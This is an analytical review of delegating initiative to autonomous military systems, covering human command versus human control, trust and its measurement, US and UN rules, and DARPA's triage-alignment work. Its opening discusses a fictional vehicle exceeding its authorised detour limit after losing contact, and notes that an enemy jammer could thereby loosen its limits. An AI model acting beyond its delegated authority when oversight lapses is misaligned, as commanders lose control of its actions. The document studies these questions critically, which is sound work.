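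On the way, the vehicle's sensors detect that it is raising more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey, which is within its authority, and it sends a short report. Then it reaches a fallen tree. The detour would add 7 per cent, and its message asking for guidance does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

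This case involves less mission command than Hepworth and colleagues suggest. The vehicle supplied options, as a staff officer might, but the commander personally chose the route, and therefore the method. The vehicle was free to decide only the details until the tree blocked the road.

At the tree, however, the vehicle's behaviour matched the commander's intent. The order required a notification but was unclear about whether to wait for an answer. A sergeant in the same place would probably have asked, heard nothing and carried on, because waiting in the woods could have killed the patient. In terms of the threshold for delegating, the value of waiting for orders had fallen sharply. The story leaves unclear how far the vehicle exceeded its limit, because the 7 per cent may or may not include the delay from the dust. If it does not, the total was 9 or 10 per cent, nearly double the limit.

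A more serious problem is that the vehicle gained authority when it lost contact. Engineers often design robots to do less when the radio fails, for example by stopping or returning to base. Hepworth and colleagues describe the opposite response as a failsafe, even though they stress that military robots face an enemy who will try to break their communications. An enemy with a jammer could loosen the vehicle's limits whenever he liked. He could do the same to a lieutenant, but by capturing one vehicle he could also learn exactly how all the others would respond, which he could not learn by capturing one lieutenant.

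Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle is fictional, yet they use the story to revise Bunker's ratings. The story can show that the vocabulary of mission command makes sense for a machine, but not that a machine has the abilities those terms describe, because they wrote the vehicle's decisions as well as its problems. They also chose a fairly easy problem. A blocked road is the most foreseeable obstacle on a forest track, and the patient stayed stable throughout. If he had begun to bleed again, concealment and speed would have conflicted, and the vehicle would have had to work out which the commander cared about more.

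### Human command and human control

Hepworth and colleagues want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control", a phrase that came into use because people feared that autonomous weapons might range over a wide area for long periods without a human supervisor. Nobody has settled on a definition of meaningful human control, but the existing ones tend to have four elements in common:

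- operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions about the system;
- they can intervene to change its settings, switch it off or stop an attack, and have time to do so;
- designers and testers have made sure that it behaves predictably and reliably;
- people are accountable for it from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues object mainly to the requirement for intervention. An enemy can jam a permanent radio link, and waiting for a human loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They also find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict it until it is barely autonomous. Under meaningful human command, testers certify the machine for a range of conditions, the commander states the purpose and limits, and the machine acts on its own within those limits. It might even divide its mission into parts and assign some to other machines.

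Kate Devitt had already introduced the term in 2023 with a proposal for "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes about medical treatment in case they lose the ability to choose. A commander would likewise decide in advance what a system may do in various situations. Hepworth and colleagues rely instead on the commander's intent, which can cover situations that nobody listed but is also easier to misread.

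One objection is that holding a commander responsible means little if he has no practical way to intervene. Suppose an armed robot out of radio contact fires on an ambulance. Its commander did not choose the target, did not know about the attack and could not have stopped it. Holding him responsible may only supply someone to blame, and it gives him no way to prevent the next mistake.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions lead up to every deployment, so a chain of people is always responsible. They would place accountability with the whole military unit and its system of training, certification and command, whereas definitions of human control focus on whether an individual can override the machine. They argue that armies already work this way. A battalion commander is still held responsible for a lieutenant's actions when her radio is dead and he cannot stop her.

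That comparison is good but incomplete. The lieutenant is also responsible for her own actions, and she could have refused to shoot. With the robot, all the responsibility falls on the people around it. A long chain of people can make this worse if each approved a small part and none could have foreseen the result. Identifying who made the decisions does not show that any of them had a fair chance to prevent the harm.

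The reply is stronger if the commander exercises control before the mission. He can set an area the robot may not leave and a time when it must stop, and both limits still apply if the radio fails. He should also know how the robot has performed in similar conditions and be free not to send it. Then he has made a real choice and can reasonably be held responsible for it. These limits can also cause harm, because a vehicle may stop when its time runs out while carrying a dying soldier.

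Hepworth and colleagues nearly concede the need for intervention. They suggest that confidence in the machine may be enough for the story's situation as long as human oversight continues, but that oversight lapsed at the tree, just as the vehicle passed its limit. The vehicle is also an ambulance, not a weapon, so their example avoids the case that most worries supporters of human control.

### Can a commander trust a machine as he trusts a soldier?

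Both assessments deny that a machine can take part in mutual trust. The case for saying so runs roughly as follows:

1. A commander trusts soldiers with initiative partly because they share his values.
2. He also trusts them because they can feel shame and the army can punish them.
3. Trust between them is mutual, since they depend on him as he depends on them.
4. A machine shares no values, cannot be shamed or punished, and does not trust anyone.
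5. So he cannot trust a machine as he trusts a soldier.

The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but many people also conclude from it that a commander should not give a machine initiative. That would follow only if the kind of trust soldiers share were the only thing that could justify delegation.

The first part to consider is shared values. In their 2018 article *"Trust but Verify"*, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguished two kinds of trust. The first depends only on whether a thing is predictable or reliable, and people can have it in a rifle or a bridge. The second is closer to trust between people and depends on understanding an agent's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argued that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for the first kind, so soldiers would need the second. In their view, the ways armed forces bought,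 trained with and deployed weapons gave soldiers no opportunity to develop it.

Their deeper trust requires stable dispositions that a person can come to know, but it does not obviously require a machine to care about anything. A vehicle that always gives up a little speed for concealment has such a disposition, whether or not it experiences a preference for trees over open ground. Hepworth and colleagues go further and describe machines as carrying the values of the nation that built them. This overstates the case, since designers may fail to build in the values they intended. But it is also too strong to claim that machines have no values in the sense that matters for predicting what they will do in a new situation.

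The difficulty is finding out what a machine's dispositions are. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant unless ordered elsewhere, because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to familiar data. The soldiers think it has become fond of him and start treating it like the platoon's dog. They might then expect it to stay with him under fire, out of a loyalty it does not have. Experiments can test whether people trust a machine more when it seems to share their values, but in this case the soldiers would trust the vehicle more with less justification.

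Nobody can shame or punish a machine. Among soldiers, fear of punishment deters misconduct, though it also makes lieutenants wait for orders when they find a bridge broken. A machine has no temptations to resist, so the people who need deterring are those who build, test and deploy it. Punishment also lets an army condemn a wrong and give victims some satisfaction, which reprogramming a robot will not do.

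Correcting a machine has one advantage over punishing a person, because engineers can install the same repair in every copy. But the copies also share faults. If twenty lieutenants each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a river each night, five or more will do so together about once in 400 nights. If twenty vehicles run the same software, and conditions cause it to err on one night in twenty, all twenty will fail together on those nights. Each vehicle is as reliable as each lieutenant, but a commander using the vehicles has much more reason to keep some people in reserve.

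Nor does a machine trust its commander in return. It does not need to, since it fears no reprimand, but the lack of mutual trust is still a loss. Australian doctrine says mutual trust sets the ethical tone of an organisation. A soldier who trusts her commander may also tell him that his order is bad, whereas a robot will object only if its designers foresaw the need.

Hepworth and colleagues therefore settle for one-way trust. In their story, the commander trusts the vehicle's abilities within defined limits, and they think this may be enough. The concept of trust allows this, because an agent doesn't need feelings for someone to depend on it.

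Confidence based on performance rests on past conditions, but initiative is for situations that nobody planned. Sixty successful evacuations in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 5 per cent, and that estimate would apply only to similar conditions. Human subordinates present the same problem to some degree. Shattuck and Woods's battalion commanders knew their officers and still rejected nearly half of their responses. But a commander can assume without any test that a new lieutenant understands she must not drive over the wounded to reach the ford, while he would have to check this with a machine.

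Experience seems to change people's confidence in machines. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. The soldiers considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than aircraft with a pilot on board, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. This doesn't show that experience made their trust more accurate, and soldiers who already liked drones may have sought them out. People fly most such drones by remote control, so the distrust can't have been only about machines making decisions.

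Hepworth and colleagues propose shaping the set of actions open to a machine, as an alternative to predicting each action or understanding the machine's values. A commander might not know which path a vehicle will take but would know that it will stay inside his sector. This is promising for limits that sensors can check, such as place, time and speed. "Do not endanger civilians" is much harder, because the machine has to recognise who is a civilian and what would endanger them, and may get either wrong. Testers would have to examine that judgement separately.

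### Command culture in the Australian Army

Officers also decide how much freedom machines get in practice, regardless of which argument is strongest. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) expected an army's shared beliefs to affect both what it sees in a new technology and how hard the technology is to adopt. For *From Tools to Teammates*, they interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert about automation and command over the decade to 2030.

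In their historical examples, the French Army's tanks in 1940 were in many respects better than Germany's, but its officers dismissed armoured manoeuvre because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an attack. The Irish Army, by contrast, embraced mechanisation between the wars, although it could hardly afford it, because machines suited its idea of a professional force.

Mission command could help or hinder officers in delegating to machines. Hepworth and colleagues quote a finding by Neads and colleagues that people saw the existing culture of mission command as "the gateway" to future command with autonomous systems. An officer who is used to stating a purpose and leaving the method to others already has some of the habits he would need. But he has also learned to base that freedom on mutual trust, so he may be reluctant to give it to a machine, which cannot trust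 him. The researchers picked seventeen officers for their range of backgrounds, so the study can show which arguments exist inside an army but not how many of its officers hold each view.

### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In the Pentagon's summary, the main requirement is that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions.

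The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* exempts unarmed platforms, so the ambulance in Hepworth and colleagues' story would fall outside it. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as an article on War on the Rocks points out. According to the article, the human judgement lies in the decision to authorise force before launch, and the phrase "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous supervision. This reading is close to meaningful human command. The directive's wording allows this reading but does not clearly settle the matter, and Michael complained in 2020 that the directive did not define "appropriate".

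In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but no new edition seems to have become public, so the 2023 wording remains the latest available.

The memorandum also requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to human control than to command at a distance, though the definition does not specify how quickly anyone must be able to act. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee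 had already endorsed a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. Hepworth and colleagues report that by 2025 the expert group there had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase keeps the word "control", which Hepworth and colleagues would like to drop, but makes the amount of control depend on the situation.

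In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the expert group may still recommend that the result become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. If Roff and Danks are right that real autonomy in war brings unpredictability, such a ban could cover many of the weapons a commander would most want to give initiative.

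## How is trust in an autonomous agent measured and its calibration scored?

If Hepworth and colleagues are right, a commander's trust in a machine can rest only on its performance within known limits. An army has to measure both his trust and the machine's reliability to find out whether he trusts it the right amount. It can estimate reliability from a record of successes and failures, but trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what people report, what they do with the machine or how their bodies respond.

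*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) matches questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals to the parts of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust. Questionnaires can measure how trustworthy a person thinks an agent is, how readily he trusts in general, and how much he trusts this agent now. Behaviour shows the risks he takes with the agent. Physiological signals might measure the attitude of trust itself while he works. Researchers often call all of these "trust", which makes their results hard to compare.

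### Questionnaires

Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires in 2000. People rate how much they agree with twelve statements about a system, for example that it is dependable or that it is deceptive.

A questionnaire should give the same result whoever scores it, give consistent results, and measure what it claims to measure. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats the last, validity, as the most important, but consistency is much easier to show. Researchers usually measure consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people's answers to different items rise and fall together. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the twelve-item scale on three AI applications in each of two studies. Alpha stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 without the second item, but that item's correlation with people's intention to use the application ranged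 from 0.31 to 0.73.

A questionnaire can have high internal consistency simply because its items repeat one question in different words. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a newer questionnaire with an alpha of 0.95, but its short form correlated only moderately with whether people relied on the advice. The questionnaire scores trust and distrust separately, which is useful if people can feel both at once. For example, an operator might trust a robot's driving and distrust its reports about the river. Kohn and colleagues also favoured two recent alternatives, the Trust of Automated Systems Test and the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, because their designers explicitly based them on a theory of trust. Many researchers still write their own questions and never validate them.

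Even validated questionnaires can mislead. Some mix items about a person's attitude with items about what the person intends to do, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Ratings of a robot collected after a mission can be influenced by knowledge of the outcome or by faulty memory, and can miss rapid changes in trust during the task, according to *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*.

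Ratings also have no natural unit. If an operator rates his trust in a robot at 5 out of 7 and it succeeds in 77.5 per cent of its tasks, those numbers don't show whether he trusts it too much. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, objected similarly to studies that compare ratings with a fixed level of reliability. A researcher could instead ask the operator how many of the next twenty tasks he expects the robot to complete. His answer would be easy to compare with the robot's record, but it would measure his expectation, not his willingness to depend on the robot. He might expect it to succeed and still refuse to let it carry a wounded soldier.

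### Behaviour

Behavioural measures of trust record what people do instead of asking them to examine their own attitudes. Researchers count how often an operator hands a task to the machine, accepts its advice, checks on it or takes back control. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, these measures share the principle that people who trust a system delegate more to it and supervise it less.

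Checking is the hardest of these acts to interpret. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers consider the inability to monitor someone essential to trust. On that view, a commander who watches a robot's camera feed all the way to the river isn't trusting the robot. But he may have no doubts about its driving and be watching only because he wants to see the river.

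Researchers can validate a behavioural measure by changing the machine's reliability and checking whether people's behaviour changes too. In one experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, participants used a system whose reliability fell from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then zero. The researchers recorded how much participants said they trusted the system and how often they complied with it. This design can distinguish people who respond to the machine's performance from people who would trust it however it performed.

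Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers, of which about 40 per cent relied on self-report, 26 per cent on behaviour and 20 per cent on both. Nearly four fifths of the user studies included some risk, but usually participants could lose only points or a bonus. Only one study involved a physical hazard, which was dismantling electric vehicle batteries. Experiments in which failure costs a few pence may poorly predict what the same people would do with an armed robot.

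Agreement can also be mistaken for reliance. If an operator and a robot both prefer the northern route, his choosing it doesn't show that the robot influenced him. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the machine's advice and let them change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used two scores from this procedure:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right. It is the share in which he switched to the machine's answer.
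- Relative self-reliance covers cases where he was right at first and the machine was wrong. It is the share in which he kept his own answer.

These scores are better suited to a robot that gives advice than to one that acts alone, because they compare the robot's decision with one a person made first. A commander who sends a robot out of radio contact makes no such decision at the fallen tree.

### Physiological signals

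Sensors can record an operator continuously, whereas a questionnaire interrupts him. Some sensors measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while functional MRI and near-infrared spectroscopy track changes in the brain's blood supply. Researchers have also tried tracking eye movements, heart rate, the face and the voice.

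Measuring brain responses is attractive because it might distinguish operators who take the same action for different reasons. One operator may send the robot because he trusts it and another because he has nothing else to send, and a record of their choices would not show the difference.

The signals are ambiguous, however. Lower skin conductance goes with greater trust in automation, but it also suggests lower mental effort and less emotional arousal, so a bored or sleepy operator could look like one who trusts his robot. Researchers usually have to interpret a signal by comparing it with ratings or behaviour, and errors in those measures can carry over. They could also lower the robot's reliability without telling the operator and see whether the signal changes, but a sudden failure would surprise and worry him as well as reduce his trust. Most of these methods need special equipment,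 so behaviour is more practical to measure outside the laboratory, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Suppose an operator supervising one robot thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of handling a crossing. With the values used earlier for the lieutenant (a gain of 10, a loss of 30, and 2 for waiting), he should delegate only above 80 per cent, so he keeps the decision. Later he is supervising six robots under fire. He has no time to deal with the crossing himself, and the value of waiting has fallen to −6. The threshold falls to 60 per cent, so he delegates. His trust in the robot has not changed, but a researcher who counted delegations would conclude that it had risen.

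*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* lists workload, risk, the environment and the automation's performance among the main influences on whether people use automation. Trust and reliance usually rise together, but the strength of the relationship varies widely.

Experiments have found large differences between people's stated trust in a machine and their reliance on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. In another study, Schmitt and colleagues gave people a conversational bot to help with comprehension questions, and called the large difference they found between stated trust and behaviour the "trust reliance paradox". Researchers who want to infer trust from reliance should at least record how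 busy people were, what they stood to lose, and what else they could have done.

### Scoring an operator's expectations

The calibration gap is trust minus trustworthiness, with both on the same scale. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking the gap while people work, counts a person as well calibrated if the gap is within a tolerance. Outside that tolerance, a positive gap is over-trust and a negative gap is under-trust. The designer chooses the tolerance and should make it smaller where mistakes are more dangerous.

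Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 per cent of tasks when its signals are clear and 60 per cent when an enemy is jamming them, and the two conditions are equally common. Its average success rate is 77.5 per cent. Adams always expects 77.5 per cent, so the average gap between his expectation and its success rate is zero. But he under-trusts the robot by 17.5 points when the signals are clear and over-trusts it by 17.5 points when they are jammed. His expectations have no resolution because they are the same in both conditions. Brown expects the actual rate in each condition, and so has no gap in either.

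The Brier score, which weather forecasters also use, combines calibration and resolution. For each task, take the operator's stated probability of success, subtract 1 if the robot succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Adams scores 0.225² on each success and 0.775² on each failure, which averages 0.174. Brown averages 0.144. The score also breaks down into three parts:

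Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − resolution

Here p is the robot's overall success rate, so the first part is 0.174 for everyone. Calibration error is the average squared gap within each condition the operator distinguishes. Resolution is the variance of the robot's true success rate across those conditions. Brown's resolution is 0.175², or 0.031, which accounts for his whole advantage.

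Two more operators show how the measures can give conflicting results. Clark knows that the robot performs worse under jamming but is too optimistic in both conditions. Davis wrongly expects the robot to perform better with jamming than without it. All four operators delegate only when they expect better than 80 per cent, the threshold from the earlier example.

| Operator | Expects, clear / jammed | Average gap | Brier score | Delegates | Average value per task |
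|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 77.5% / 77.5% | 0 | 0.174 | Never | 2 |
| Brown | 95% / 60% | 0 | 0.144 | Only when clear | 5 |
| Clark | 97% / 82% | +12 points | 0.168 | Always | 1 |
| Davis | 60% / 95% | 0 | 0.266 | Only when jammed | −2 |

Davis has a perfect average gap but makes the worst decisions, so an army that reports only the average could miss a serious problem. The Brier score reveals this problem, but it ranks Clark above Adams even though Clark's decisions are worth less. Clark's estimate for jamming is just above the 80 per cent threshold, so he sends the robot into conditions where it loses 6 per task on average. The Brier score doesn't account for where the threshold lies, so testers who know what a decision is worth should also report its value.

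They also need many trials. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 jammed tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent, so Adams's 77.5 per cent would not be clearly wrong. Distinguishing Adams from Brown by their Brier scores alone would take about 75 tasks, the point at which the expected difference between the scores is twice its standard error.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and hindsight

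The over-reliance rate is the share of the agent's failures in which a person relied on it, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its successes in which the person did not. In 200 tasks, half of them jammed, the robot would fail at 45 and succeed at 155. Brown relies on it in 5 of the failures, an over-reliance rate of 11 per cent, and declines to rely on it in 60 of the successes, an under-reliance rate of 39 per cent. He knows everything the operators could know about this robot and decides correctly on that knowledge, but he still looks too suspicious because the rates depend on how each task turned out.

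Under-reliance is also hard to observe in the field. If Brown does the jammed tasks himself, nobody finds out which ones the robot would have completed. Testers can find out by having the robot attempt the same tasks in a simulation.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified a worse problem with the usual definition, under which reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Suppose an operator and a robot disagree on 30 occasions about which of two routes is safe, and the robot is right on 20. The operator follows it on 15 of those 20 and on 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. He makes 11 mistakes, 6 from following bad advice and 5 from rejecting good advice, which suggests that his main fault is over-reliance. But he would have made only 10 mistakes if he had followed the robot every time, so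 by that comparison he relied on it too little.

Guo and colleagues therefore defined reliance as the probability of following the machine when it disagrees with the person. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. They divided a person's shortfall from that ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In the jamming example, an operator who delegated a random half of the tasks would have Brown's level of reliance but earn only 1.5 per task, so all of his loss would be discrimination loss.

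This is close to the distinction between calibration and resolution, but it describes choices rather than beliefs. Adams's problem is that his expectations lack resolution, but because he never delegates, all of his loss counts as reliance loss. To learn why someone relies badly, a researcher still has to ask what he expected.

The division changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted earlier experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on it somewhat too much, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly, and that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan,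 the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker could gain very little from combining their judgments.

The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Each test question was different, so Guo and colleagues had to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known about it. Their main method treats the observed answers as if they were predictable in advance, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could perform, and therefore the loss. They reported that a more conservative method supported the same conclusions.

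### Rival definitions of appropriate trust

Researchers disagree on what the right amount of trust is. Mehrotra and colleagues define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about an agent's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. They call trust warranted only when the agent's trustworthiness caused it. A commander who correctly guesses that a robot is 95 per cent reliable has appropriate trust, but it is not warranted. If an update made the robot less reliable, his trust would not fall. Warranted trust is probably the better standard for mission command, since both conditions and software change.

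Other researchers define appropriateness by behaviour, but disagree about which behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three approaches. Ten studies took the traditional view and compared the final decision with the machine's advice. Another ten took the appropriateness view and counted only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed about what was right. Two took the dominance view and considered whether the machine's influence helped or harmed.

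| First decision, advice, final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

An operator who corrects a mistake because of good advice is relying appropriately under one view and over-relying under another. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis argued for common measures and warned that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not carry over to trained soldiers.

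Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to judging trust by its calibration when a problem is poorly defined. Scoring calibration requires knowing the correct answer and assumes that the goals and options stay fixed. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and injures his head in a storm. His trust in the advice was perfectly calibrated, but he had asked about distance when he should have been considering whether to wait, turn back or find cover.

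This is a serious objection for mission command, because subordinates need initiative most in situations that nobody defined beforehand. A robot with an excellent record at finding fords may be useless when the right decision is not to cross. But even without an answer fixed in advance, a commander can judge afterwards whether a decision matched his intent, and those judgements could be used to score his earlier expectations. He still lacks a record of similar situations from which to form those expectations. Benk and Sokol would rather judge how people and machines work out the problem together, though they admit that few people would call the hiker's decision a success.

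### The Army's attempt to measure soldiers' trust

In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which has also produced a guidebook on testing weapons. It asked a laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. The laboratory's researchers, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, described data from 114 soldiers at six events:

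- 13 soldiers in a table-top wargame with imagined forces of 2030 and 2040;
- 10 at a demonstration of four drone systems;
- 26 in a virtual environment with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot;
- 18 in three weeks of mock combat;
- 23 at an event where engineers connected sensors, weapons and vehicles through one network;
- 24 at live-fire trials, 18 with the drone and 6 with the robot.

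The researchers thought existing questionnaires, validated mostly on civilians and inexperienced military personnel, missed what matters in battle. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, they wrote one in which soldiers say whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. They also fixed recorders and cameras to soldiers and spent a month with them, from before their training on the new equipment until after the mock battles.

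Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the responses from the mock combat, the virtual environment and the engineering event, to find groups of questions that people answered in similar ways. Three groups made some sense: whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd, because positive questions about trust counted negatively towards it. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or covered two things at once. The three events involved at most 67 soldiers, which is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

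The live-fire trials could have tested calibration well, because the researchers assigned soldiers to groups in which the drone had different levels of success. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its aim and complete a round of practice. The paper reports no trust scores from any of the events and does not compare trust with reliability, and the researchers were still analysing the recordings. The paper shows that an army can collect this kind of data from soldiers in the field, and that the first questionnaire needed more work.

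### Has anyone measured trust in people the same way?

Psychologists measured trust in people long before they measured trust in machines. Kohn and colleagues trace the methods back to ratings of public speakers' character and to the scales of interpersonal trust that came into wide use in the 1970s and 1980s. But no study seems to have scored a commander's trust in his human subordinates for calibration and resolution. The large meta-analyses of teams correlated trust with performance, and the correlation can be high even if every commander expects far too much of his subordinates.

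*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) came closer to treating people and machines equally. It proposed that testers who assess a person's attention and judgement should also assess how the machine processes information and makes decisions. The measures for humans and for machines both include reliance, error rates and decision quality, but trust appears only among the measures for humans and for the team. The paper offers a framework for testing mixed teams and reports no comparison of a commander's trust in human and machine subordinates. The Armaments Center's "battle buddy" questions do compare people and machines directly, but they record a preference, and a soldier may prefer his friend to a robot for reasons other than reliability.

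Researchers could obtain the missing measurement by adding one question to Shattuck and Woods's simulation. Before watching the tapes, each battalion commander would estimate the probability that each company commander's response would match his own. The commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses. A commander who had put every probability at 53 per cent would have had a Brier score of about 0.25, and one who had put them all at 90 per cent would have scored 0.38, where lower is better. Operators could make the same estimates for robots facing the same situations, and researchers could then compare how well people judge each kind of subordinate.

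The comparison would still be harder to make for people. A commander's trust can change how a lieutenant performs, but not how a robot does. A robot can also repeat a task 75 times in a simulator without getting tired or remembering the last attempt, while a lieutenant might face a handful of unforeseen situations in a year. Pooling results from many lieutenants would measure how well commanders judge lieutenants in general, but a commander at the river needs to know about the particular lieutenant under their command.

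## When do people delegate decisions to machines, and do they choose well?

Trust matters to an army mainly because it affects who gets to decide. *In the Moment*, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tests whether people delegate more readily to a machine that decides as they would. The argument about mutual trust left open whether a soldier would trust a machine more if it appeared to share his values, and the programme's experiments address that question.

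### Triage without an agreed answer

DARPA (2022) intended the programme to match algorithms to trusted human decision-makers in situations where even experts disagree. Engineers can compare a self-driving car's decisions with an agreed right answer, but two good medics who each have time to save only one of two casualties may choose differently without either being plainly wrong.

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and contrasts this with the usual focus on technical performance, such as error rates. The programme, which Matt Turek managed, looked at human characteristics that engineers might build into a machine, including tolerance for risk, respect for rules, and values. This is a narrow kind of trust, since a medic might rely on a machine to read a pulse but not let it choose whom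 to treat.

DARPA (2023) divided the work among contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measured how people decide, Kitware and Parallax built the machines, and CACI ran the evaluation. This keeps the builders from evaluating their own machines, although researchers from BBN and Kitware share authorship of the main military results with CACI's evaluators. The first phase covered triage in small units. DARPA planned to move on to mass-casualty events, and the second phase, which began in April 2025, also covered cyber security.

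### Setting a machine to one medic's profile

The programme calls the traits it measures key decision-maker attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four of them with military medics:

- merit focus, which is how much a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened;
- affiliation focus, which is how much he favours patients close to his own unit;
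- personal safety, which is how much he puts his own safety first when treating patients in danger;
- search or stay, which is how much he prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones he has found.

Other studies in the programme used different attributes. A triage dataset described in *ALIGN* (2025) has six, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) concentrated on two: the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible, even if that means passing over the worst injured, and the priority he gives to patients likely to function well afterwards.

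Researchers measure an attribute by giving the medic a series of hard choices designed to reveal it. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 answers per scenario, which was more than they could collect. They used fewer and turned them into a smooth curve by kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small hump and adds the humps together. The curve shows both the medic's average and his consistency, but smoothing six answers adds no information to them.

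Engineers then have to make a machine follow the profile. In the system described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a language model reads a few worked examples and rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple calculation, rather than the language model, then chooses the patient by picking the option closest to the medic's profile.

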